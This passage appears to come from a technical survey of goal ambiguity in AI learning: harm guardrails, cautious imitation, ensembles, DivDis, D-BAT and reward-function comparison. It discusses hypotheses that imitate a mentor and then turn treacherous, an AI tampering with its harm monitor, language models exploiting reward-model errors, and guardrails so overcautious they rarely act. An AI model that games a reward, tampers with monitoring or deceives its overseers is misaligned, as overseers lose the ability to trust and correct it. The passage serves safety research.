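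For the coin example, suppose the four weights are the starting point and δ = 0.05. If the coin is the true goal, α must be below 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. The rule compares α with shares of 1 for the wall, 0.06/0.96 ≈ 0.063 for the coin, 0.03/0.99 ≈ 0.030 for *c* OR *w*, and 0.01 for *c* AND *w*. All of these exceed 0.003, so all four hypotheses stay in and the learner asks about both disputed inputs, as it does under unanimity.

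The cut-off still removes most of the odd hypotheses from a large class, because each member of the set must increase the running total by at least a fraction α, and the total can't exceed 1. With α = 0.002 and a leading hypothesis at 0.90, the set has at most 53 members, however large the class is.

The paper applies the bound to a case of goal ambiguity in which the harm signal could mark either harm that has occurred or harm that the monitoring system has recorded. These two hypotheses agree while the monitoring works, so the data can't separate them. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both until the monitoring first fails. If tampering with the monitor counts as harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any data about tampering exist.

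### An experiment with an exploding machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, each with ten known yes/no features. A hidden list specifies which features count toward the reward. Pulling a lever gives a reward equal to the number of its features on the list, plus random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough to calculate the posterior weights exactly. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the levers with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Otherwise an episode lasts up to 25 pulls.

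Each guardrail rejected a pull if its estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a threshold *C*. Over 10,000 episodes:

- A guardrail that knew the true list had almost no explosions when *C* was small, but many at *C* = 0.1. A 10% risk on every pull adds up to a 93% risk over 25 pulls.
- A guardrail that used the posterior average had no explosions at small *C* and frequent ones at larger *C*. It generally earned less than the one that knew the list.
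- The relative cut-off depended heavily on α. Close to 0, it rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. Close to 1, it rejected few pulls and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- The product rule was about as cautious as the cut-off with a low α.

The theorem covers only the cautious end of this range. Each list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so δ = 0.05 requires α below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. The experiment therefore supports the safety claim but gives little evidence that a guardrail can keep the guarantee while still letting the agent do much. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of pulls that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion.

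The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem, because simple hypotheses that fit any amount of data may still classify harmless actions as harmful. One suggested remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Computing the weights is another obstacle, but Bengio suggests in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior, so a stronger system could also be safer.

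*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer guardrail that again uses the average harm probability across hypotheses. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, relative to abstaining, by more than a set amount. If the risk of harm is 1% from abstaining and 7% (the average in the coin example) from acting, acting multiplies the odds of harm by about 7.5, and a strict limit would block it. But if the only hypothesis that predicts harm has a weight of 0.0001, the odds rise by only 1%, and most limits would let the action through. The design also assumes that abstaining is the safe option, which may not be true for a system already driving a car.

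### Harm overall and harm per action

Two recent papers on causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what, use the same worst-case rule. *CIVeX* (2026) checks the actions of language agents that manage databases and other software. The agent may act only if the lower confidence limit on the action's benefit is at least zero under every candidate graph. Adding more graphs doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a harmful action would still have to pass the test under the true graph. If passing under any one of *K* graphs were enough, each test would have to be *K* times as strict.

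The guarantee limits how often the agent both acts and does harm, but it doesn't directly limit the share of its actions that are harmful. If the limit is 1% of all proposals and the agent rejects 99% of them, every action it takes could be harmful. A very cautious system can therefore look safe by this measure simply because it seldom acts. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) proves a similar bound, based on the chance that the true graph is no longer in the set, and gives the same warning.

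### When the prior is wrong by a known factor

To set α, a designer needs a lower limit on the weight of the true hypothesis. Taylor's 2016 talk for MIRI states a more general requirement, the *grain of truth* condition. Let *Q* be the learner's prior and *P* the unknown correct one. For every function *f* from inputs to labels,

*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*) / *k*.

The learner's prior may give far too much weight to wrong functions, as long as it gives every function at least 1/*k* of the weight that the correct prior gives it. If the learner's prior leaves out a function that might be true, *k* is infinite. Without some such condition, little can be proved, because the correct prior could favour exactly the functions that the learner considers negligible.

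Multiplying both sides by the harm under each function and summing over the functions shows that the expected harm under *P* is at most *k* times the expected harm under *Q*. To keep the true figure below 5%, a learner should therefore keep its own estimate below 5%/*k*.

If the correct prior in the coin example gives the coin a probability of 1, then *k* is at least 1/0.06, or about 17. The learner must keep its own estimate of the error below 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003, which is also the limit on α. The weight threshold then rises from 90% to 99.7%, and the learner asks about both inputs. A weight threshold can therefore be safe only if the designer sets it according to how badly the prior might underrate the true goal. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a learner can do well under the condition while avoiding catastrophes in some settings, but the work was unfinished.

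### Imitating a mentor with the lowest plausible probabilities

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the relative cut-off to a learner that imitates its mentor. Each hypothesis is now a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action the mentor might take. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. Keep the policies that pass the cut-off α.
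2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use the probability left over to let the mentor choose.

Suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while another goes each way with probability 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.2. If both policies assign the same probabilities to the mentor's actions, the imitator never asks, even when those actions are random.

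Taking the minimum also avoids a weakness of averaging. A common way to restrain an agent is to penalize it for straying from a model of trusted behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, shows that this restraint becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the model is a Bayesian average, and reports some supporting evidence from a fine-tuned language model. An average gives some probability to any action that even one surviving hypothesis allows, whereas the minimum is zero if any plausible hypothesis rules the action out. The paper proposes replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

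The theorems about the imitator assume that the mentor's true policy is in the class. The environment never has to restart:

- The probability of asking tends to zero, although the total number of questions may be infinite.
- The true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/P(true policy).
- If it does stay, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the mentor's.
- If, in addition, the environment responds in the same way whoever acts, the average difference per step between the two courses of events tends to zero.
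- Under the same conditions, events that are extremely unlikely when the mentor acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts.

In a toy test, the mentor chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation specified four yes/no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and each client wanted a particular random mix. A client quit if the recommendations became 100 times as probable under some other mix as under the one the client wanted. The class had 3¹² = 531,441 policies, and α was 10⁻¹⁴.

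Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client quit. This was about 4% of the recommendations, since most steps involved no client. The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. The leading policy gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11 because a policy with about a four-millionth of the leader's weight gave the lower figure.

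The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem caps the sum of the cubed asking probabilities at about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway in a run of that length. The guarantee about unlikely events is also weak. With two possible actions, a true policy with half the prior weight, α = 0.025 and a single step, the bound on an event's probability drops below 1 only if the mentor would cause the event with a probability below about 10⁻⁸⁶. Cohen and colleagues say better rates may be possible, and they list two of the method's main weaknesses as the need to choose α and the need to include the true policy in the set of policies considered.

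### Whether the number of questions can stay manageable

In an online discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post presenting the imitator, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses about the mentor, one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions to make. On one decision, all 999 wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis objects to the right action. The learner therefore sees a 999-to-1 split on every decision. If it follows the majority, it is right 999 times and causes one catastrophe. To avoid the catastrophe, it has to ask about essentially every decision. In general, the number of questions in such cases grows in proportion to 1/P(true hypothesis).

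Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a rule between majority and unanimity. It assumes that the dangerous hypotheses have total weight at most *m* and that the true hypothesis has weight at least *p*. The learner acts if one answer's weight exceeds the other's by more than *m*, or if no hypothesis supports the other answer. While the surviving weight is much larger than *m*, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis with weight *p* or more. The learner asks roughly log₂(1/*m*) + *m*/*p* questions in total. With *m* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.0001, this is about 107, compared with 10,000 for 1/*p*.

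The saving disappears if the wrong goals have a large total weight. In the coin example, the weights of the two sides differ by 0.82 on one disputed input and 0.86 on the other. A designer who assumed *m* = 0.1 would let the learner act on both inputs, and it would be wrong both times if the coin was the goal. The wrong goals have a total weight of 0.94, and with *m* set that high, the rule requires unanimity.

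How large *m*/*p* would be for advanced systems is disputed. The worry is about hypotheses that predict the mentor correctly until a chosen moment and then recommend something harmful. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require far too many questions to be practical. Kosoy was more optimistic and argued that most flaws in a prior would affect *m* and *p* in similar ways. Cohen expected the honest hypothesis to be simpler, because a treacherous one has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so a treacherous hypothesis might still have a shorter description than an honest model of the mentor.

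## Building a set of neural networks that covers the consistent functions

Any rule for how much agreement to require needs a set of hypotheses to compare. For a neural network, the hypotheses are the functions it computes under different settings of its weights. The weights are continuous, so there are infinitely many settings, and each training run finds one. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), computing the exact set of good solutions is generally intractable for neural networks. Algorithms for computing it exist for simpler models such as decision trees, and *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) approximates the set for one restricted kind of image network.

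The exact set would also be of little use. Large networks can represent almost any labelling of inputs outside the training data, so a learner that required unanimity would abstain on all those inputs. A builder needs a handful of networks that includes the rules a person might plausibly have meant.

Because real data are noisy, researchers usually also include networks that fit slightly worse than the best one. The models whose error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error form the *Rashomon set*, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

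### What different random seeds find

The usual substitute for the full set is a *deep ensemble*. The builder trains the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Ensembles commonly have five networks, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond that.

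In the coin example, suppose that reaching the wall is the simpler rule, so each training run has a 99% chance of learning *w* and a 1% chance of learning *c*. There is then a 95% chance that five independent runs all learn *w*. In that case, the ensemble agrees on both disputed inputs, so the learner never asks, and both its answers are wrong if the designers meant the coin. The builder would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one network that learned *c*.

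Five unanimous runs are also weak evidence of what further runs would learn. Even if each run had a 45% chance of learning something other than the wall, all five would still learn the wall 5% of the time.

Training from different random seeds produces different functions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks by the share of test images on which their predicted labels differed. On small photographs in ten categories, snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions, while networks from different seeds differed much more. They also tried four ways to make variants of one trained network with less computation, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. At a given accuracy, the variants disagreed with the original less than separately trained networks did, and the gap widened for harder problems and more powerful networks.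 *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still recommends dropout for sampling the Rashomon set because it takes much less computation than retraining. But if Fort and colleagues' results carry over, even a thousand dropout variants may add little to the first network.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that score equally well on test data resembling the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how differently such predictors can behave on other data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1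 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

The same thing happened with a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two copies that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four camera types used in training, but their reliability differed markedly for a fifth type.

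D'Amour and colleagues also measured how often pairs of networks disagreed. One of their stress tests was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The second group of networks, called BiT, consisted of 30 copies fine-tuned from a single pretrained network. The last column follows from the other two, because the two networks in a pair can't both be right on more images than they get right on average.

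| Networks and test images | Average accuracy | Disagreement between pairs | Same wrong answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | at least 8.1% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | at least 23.2% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | at least 7.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | at least 22.7% |

Disagreement rose on the unfamiliar images, so it gives some warning. But two BiT networks agreed on 74.7% of the ObjectNet images, and at least 30% of those shared answers were wrong. A larger ensemble would be unanimous less often, though we can't tell from these figures how many of the shared errors it would catch.

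Sometimes the intended rule isn't in the Rashomon set. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so a rule that uses the ink can fit the training data better than any rule about the lesion itself. If ε is small, the rule about the lesion is outside the set, so sampling from the set can't find it.

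Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested 13 ensembles to see whether they disagree more on unfamiliar data than the uncertainty of their individual members would predict. They compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, and found almost the same disagreement on both. A single larger network also matched the ensembles' improvements in estimating uncertainty. An ensemble therefore gives little extra warning where every member is confident. Five networks that have all learned the wall as the goal may well be confident when the coin is moved.

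One response is to reward the members for disagreeing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on nearly 600 ensembles and found that it improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. They applied the reward to predictions on the labelled training data, where large networks are mostly confident and right. All consistent hypotheses give the same answers on those data, so rewarding disagreement there pushes networks out of the consistent set. A builder who wants to force disagreement should do so on inputs whose answers the labels don't determine.

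### DivDis: several heads and a few labels

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a method called DivDis. Besides the labelled training data, DivDis needs a set of unlabelled inputs, called the target set, from the setting where the system will work.

1. Build one network with several output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. Each head represents one hypothesis.
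2. Train every head to predict the training labels.
3. At the same time, run the heads on the target set and penalize each pair for the mutual information between their predictions, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's.
4. If necessary, add a penalty that keeps each head's mix of labels on the target set close to an expected mix, so that no head gives every input the same label.
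5. Ask for the labels of the few target inputs on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

Suppose the target set in the coin example has equal numbers of all four kinds of episode. Two heads that both learn *w* share 1 bit of information. A head that learns *c* AND *w* shares 0.31 bits with one that learns *w*, and 0.12 bits with one that learns *c* OR *w*. Heads that learn *c* and *w* share none, because whether the agent reached the wall reveals nothing about whether it touched the coin. The mutual-information penalty therefore favours one head for the coin and one for the wall, even though no labelled episode separates them.

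A simpler penalty on agreement could produce a head that predicts the opposite of *w* on every target example while still depending only on the wall. The mutual information between the two heads is 1 bit, so DivDis penalizes this pair as heavily as two identical heads.

The heads *c* and *w* disagree on both disputed inputs, so at first a learner that used them would ask in the same cases as one with the full consistent set. But suppose the true goal is *c* OR *w*, and the mentor says that the coin without the wall earns a reward. The learner drops *w*, leaving only *c*, which wrongly predicts "no reward" for the wall without the coin. To avoid this, a builder could retrain the heads after each answer, so that the second head can become *c* OR *w*. A system that defers would have to keep several heads, whereas DivDis keeps one and answers every time.

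Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8%. Using the extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, since they couldn't use labels to select a rule that neither network had learned. DivDis got 82.4%. With four labels from the target set, it also did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

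On real medical data, the gain was smaller. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that treats it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. DivDis raised a standard measure of accuracy on patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Two of the experiments come close to measuring coverage. In a simple problem with points on a plane, 20 heads spread across the whole range of straight-line boundaries that fitted the training data. The other experiment used collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the training label perfectly. With four heads, as many as there were pictures, the best head for each picture reached 99.4% accuracy for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for the photograph. DivDis barely found the photograph rule, the hardest of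 the four, since chance was 50% and a network that learned the photograph directly could reach 68.7%.

### D-BAT and the choice of unlabelled data

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first network in the ordinary way. The second must also fit the training labels, but it incurs a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. If the two networks give the label 1 probabilities *p* and *q*, the penalty for that input is

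−ln[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

The expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn independently from the two networks differ. The penalty is 1.7 if both networks give a probability of 0.9, and 0.2 if the second gives 0.1 instead.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a case like the coin and the wall, where two yes/no features predict the label equally well. If the first network has learned *w*, the second must answer "reward" for the coin alone and "no reward" for the wall alone to disagree with it on both disputed inputs, and that rule is *c*. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the two features have different values.

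In one experiment, either colour or shape was enough to identify the digits in the training images. An ordinary network scored 12.3% on test digits with random colours, while the better of D-BAT's two networks scored 90.2%. A harder task paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks, and chance accuracy was 50%. D-BAT scored 73.3% on this task when its unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but 58.0% when the photographs in them showed frogs, cats and other categories instead.

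In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the share of unlabelled inputs on which the misleading rule gave the right label. D-BAT did best when the share was 0%, because it looks for a rule that always disagrees with the first. DivDis did best at 50%, where the two rules are independent. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the share moved away from these values. As the share approached 100%, both methods fell to chance.

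Unlabelled CoinRun levels where every coin is at the wall would therefore be useless to both methods. The builder needs levels where the coin has moved, but nobody has to label them or suspect that the coin matters. These two methods were tested on images and text, but another method, ACE, produces two reward hypotheses for CoinRun.

### Hypotheses that nobody would mean

Forcing networks to disagree can also produce a hypothesis that gets every training label wrong. In a two-dimensional example, Benoit and colleagues show that when the misleading rule is right on half of the unlabelled inputs, D-BAT's first hypothesis fits all the training labels and its second is the exact opposite of the first. D-BAT permits this because it weighs training errors against agreement instead of forbidding training errors.

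Other invented rules also fit the training data perfectly. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails if distinguishing the unlabelled inputs from the training inputs is easier than learning a second useful feature. Suppose the unlabelled CoinRun levels have a new background colour. The second network could learn "reach the wall against the old background, but avoid it against the new one". No designer would intend this rule, but it disagrees with *w* on every unlabelled level. The learner would therefore ask about every level with the new background, even when the agent reaches both the coin and the wall. One answer from the mentor could rule it out, but a flexible network can represent many similar rules.

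Adding more hypotheses doesn't guarantee that a sensible one will be among them. Benoit and colleagues prove that for 1,000 unlabelled inputs there are 1,999 hypotheses that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the inputs, and are each correct on at most half. DivDis and D-BAT often do well with just two hypotheses because network training favours certain kinds of rule.

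The results therefore depend heavily on the type of network and its pretraining. Switching from the best choice to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five didn't recover the loss. The best network also depended on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using ResNet-18, a network designed for images. With another unlabelled set and the same training data, it reached 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using ResNet-18.

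### Reward models that share their pretraining

Companies often train language models to get high scores from a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so that its scores rise while its responses get worse. This is called overoptimization, and an ensemble of reward models may reduce it if the members make different errors.

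In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, starting from the same pretrained model and changing only the seed. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five models. Taking the lowest score is a worst-case rule like the one Bengio and colleagues use for harm.

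In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the ensemble chose the one with the highest combined score. There was no overoptimization with the two cautious rules, but there was with the average when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

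Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used real human preference data for two of its three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to share errors and overrate the same responses.

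On a summarization task, another model compared summaries chosen by the largest reward models with summaries from the original language model. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

Separate pretraining didn't remove all the shared errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with separate pretraining, about half of a chat assistant's answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the ensemble members favoured these changes, so their disagreement didn't reveal the errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging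 can't remove an error that all the judges share, and that their disagreement can't reveal it.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a formula that shows why shared pretraining matters. Let *q* be the chance that a fine-tuned network makes a particular error, given its pretrained starting point. If *k* networks share one starting point, the chance that they all make the error is the average of *q*ᵏ over possible starting points. If they have separate starting points, it is the *k*th power of the average of *q*, which is never larger. Suppose half of all starting points always lead to the wall goal and the other half never do. Five networks will then all learn the wall goal 50% of the time if they share their pretraining, but only about 3% of the time if they are pretrained separately.

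Builders often use one pretrained model for the whole ensemble anyway to save money. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward heads on one frozen language model. Each head computes a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers, which the frozen model produces for each response. If two responses get identical numbers, every head must score them equally, whatever its seed.

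### Measuring how much of the set is covered

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the good networks found by a particular set of training procedures. It treats the number of such networks as a rough indication of the size of the full Rashomon set. That number doesn't measure how well the networks cover the possible goals, because a thousand networks with different weights may all have learned the wall as their goal.

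Chance also affects what the sample contains. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats retrained networks as random draws from the Rashomon set and points out that two ensembles built the same way can give different predictions for the same input. With a 1% chance per run of learning the coin, about one in 20 five-network ensembles would contain a coin network and lead the agent to ask about the moved coin, while with the others it would act without asking.

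Combining the networks' predictions can also hide the right rule, even when the set contains it. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) warns that the most common set of predictions can outweigh the rest, and recommends removing some of the near-duplicates. If 95 networks have learned to go to the wall and five to go to the coin, an average follows the wall. A unanimity rule avoids this problem because a single coin network is enough to make the learner ask.

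Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the Rashomon set an ensemble covers for a large pretrained model. The collage experiment could measure coverage because its designers built in the four rules. Testers can measure it in other systems by planting ambiguities whose possible answers they already know.

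## Comparing reward functions instead of labels

Two hypotheses about a yes/no label disagree on an input when their outputs differ. Reward functions output numbers, so the same test would find disagreement between them almost everywhere, even though many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. A learner that deferred over every numerical difference would ask many questions whose answers could not change what it does.

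### Different numbers, same preferences

Suppose an agent can leave a level by two routes, one past a coin and the other over a ledge. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Step or route | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| start → coin | 10 | 5 |
| coin → exit | 0 | 10 |
| start → ledge | 0 | 10 |
| ledge → exit | 0 | −15 |
| **Total by the coin** | 10 | 15 |
| **Total by the ledge** | 0 | −5 |

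The two reward functions differ on every step, and the first move with the highest immediate reward is different under each. But the coin route has the higher total reward under both, so an agent that plans ahead will take it under either one.

Two operations turn function A into function B. *Positive linear scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, here 2. *Potential shaping* then gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. The discount factor γ, which is 1 in this example, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. Φ is 5 at the start, −10 at the coin, 15 at the ledge and 0 at the exit. Each route adds its middle state's potential once and subtracts it once, so shaping lowers both totals by 5 and can't change their order.

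A third operation, *S′-redistribution*, matters when actions have random results. If a jump lands on the coin half the time, rewards of 10 for landing and 0 for missing have the same average as rewards of 6 and 4.

Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of these three operations. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use this result to build a better measure of distance between reward functions. They point out that raw numerical distance can also understate a disagreement, since a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. Their method removes the harmless differences before it compares anything:

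1. Fix any policy and calculate each state's value under it, meaning the expected total reward from there on.
2. From the expected reward for each step, subtract the value of the current state and add the discounted value of the next one.
3. Divide the results by their overall size, then measure the distance.

In the example, if the policy chooses each route half the time, the second operation turns function A into (5, 0, −5, 0) and function B into (10, 0, −10, 0). Dividing each function by its size makes them identical, so the distance between them is zero. When the distance is small but not zero, it limits how much an agent can lose under one function by optimizing the other.

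### Differences that matter only in a new environment

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat ambiguity about the reward as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. With unlimited data and a fixed environment, most of the common data sources they study meet this criterion when the reward is used to find an optimal policy.

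A difference between reward functions that is harmless during training can matter when the environment changes. In the jumping example, all pairs of rewards for landing on the coin and missing it are equivalent during training if they average 5, including −90 for landing and 100 for missing. If the agent later becomes able to land every time, the jump is worth 10, 6 or −90, depending on which of the equivalent functions the learner picked. The paper proves more generally that when the results of an action change, data that leave S′-redistribution undetermined allow the learned function to give that action any expected reward. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Potential shaping is safer, since it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A builder should therefore compare reward hypotheses using the dynamics of the environment where the agent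 will act.

### Agreement on rewards, best plans and acceptable plans

Even reward functions that rank plans differently may leave the agent with something safe to do. Suppose somebody has moved the coin away from the wall, and touching it no longer ends the episode. Achieving the goal earns 10 points and each unit of time costs 1. The agent has three plans, which take 3, 4 and 5 units of time:

| Plan | Coin | Wall | Coin OR wall | Both at the same moment |
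|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin and stop | 7 | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| Reach the wall without the coin | −4 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Take the coin, then reach the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

If we set aside the last column for now, the other three hypotheses disagree about the rewards of the first two plans. Stopping at the coin is the best plan under two of them, and skipping it is best under the third, so a learner that required agreement on the best plan would have to ask.

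But suppose any plan that achieves the goal is acceptable, even if it takes longer than necessary. Taking the coin and then reaching the wall is acceptable under all three hypotheses, though it isn't the best plan under any of them. The learner can follow this plan without knowing which goal is right, and it loses at most 2 points by doing so. The plan also works if the goal is coin AND wall, as long as the agent may do the two things at different times.

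It fails if "AND" means touching the coin while at the wall. That reading fits the training data, because the coin was always next to the wall. Now that the coin has moved, no plan can achieve this goal. Adding this one hypothesis therefore rules out the only plan that was acceptable under all the others, and the learner has to ask.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a task by an ordering of policies and a set of acceptable policies, each at least as good as every policy outside the set. A reward function is aligned with the task if it scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Suppose there are *N* acceptable policies and a set of candidate reward functions that includes at least one aligned function. Any policy that ranks among the top *N* under every candidate must be acceptable, because the acceptable policies fill the top *N*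 places under the aligned function. The learner doesn't need to know which candidate is aligned. The assumption that the set contains one is a weaker form of realizability.

Since *N* is usually unknown, their practical method minimizes the largest *regret*, the gap between a plan's score and the best available score under the same reward function. In the table, the largest regret is 9 for stopping at the coin, 11 for skipping it and 2 for doing both. On several complex imitation tasks with few demonstrations, the method did better than standard ways of learning a reward from an expert.

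However, a plan can have low regret and still fail. With the last column included, the third plan's largest regret is still 2, because every plan fails under that hypothesis and this one scores only 2 points below the best. A learner that minimized regret would go ahead with it. If the mentor could move the coin back to the wall, asking would be better, but regret is calculated only against the plans on the agent's list, and asking is not one of them.

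### Inverse Reward Design

A written reward function can also leave the goal ambiguous. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. A robot that took the function literally would drive straight through lava to reach the target.

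Their proposal is to treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments she has in mind. If two intended goals would call for the same behaviour there, her choice of reward can't show which one she meant. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the posterior weight of a candidate *w* is proportional to

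P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ) / Z(*w*).

P(*w*) is the prior, and φ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in training. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

If the training map has no lava, the robot encounters none, whichever reward the designer writes. The candidate's weight for lava is then multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(*w*), so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, even if she explicitly gave lava a weight of zero. The robot still learns about dirt and grass, because their weights affected its training behaviour.

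The robot then plans cautiously by sampling reward functions from the posterior and picking the route with the best worst-case score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this needs a reference point. Suppose route X scores 3 and 1 under two reward functions, while route Y scores 0 and 2. The worst scores are 1 for X and 0 for Y, so the robot picks X. Adding 10 to both routes' scores under the first function doesn't change which route scores higher under it, but the worst scores are now 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the robot switches to Y. To prevent this, they made all the sampled functions give the same value to a reference, such as the starting state. The reference that worked best was the average mix of features from training.

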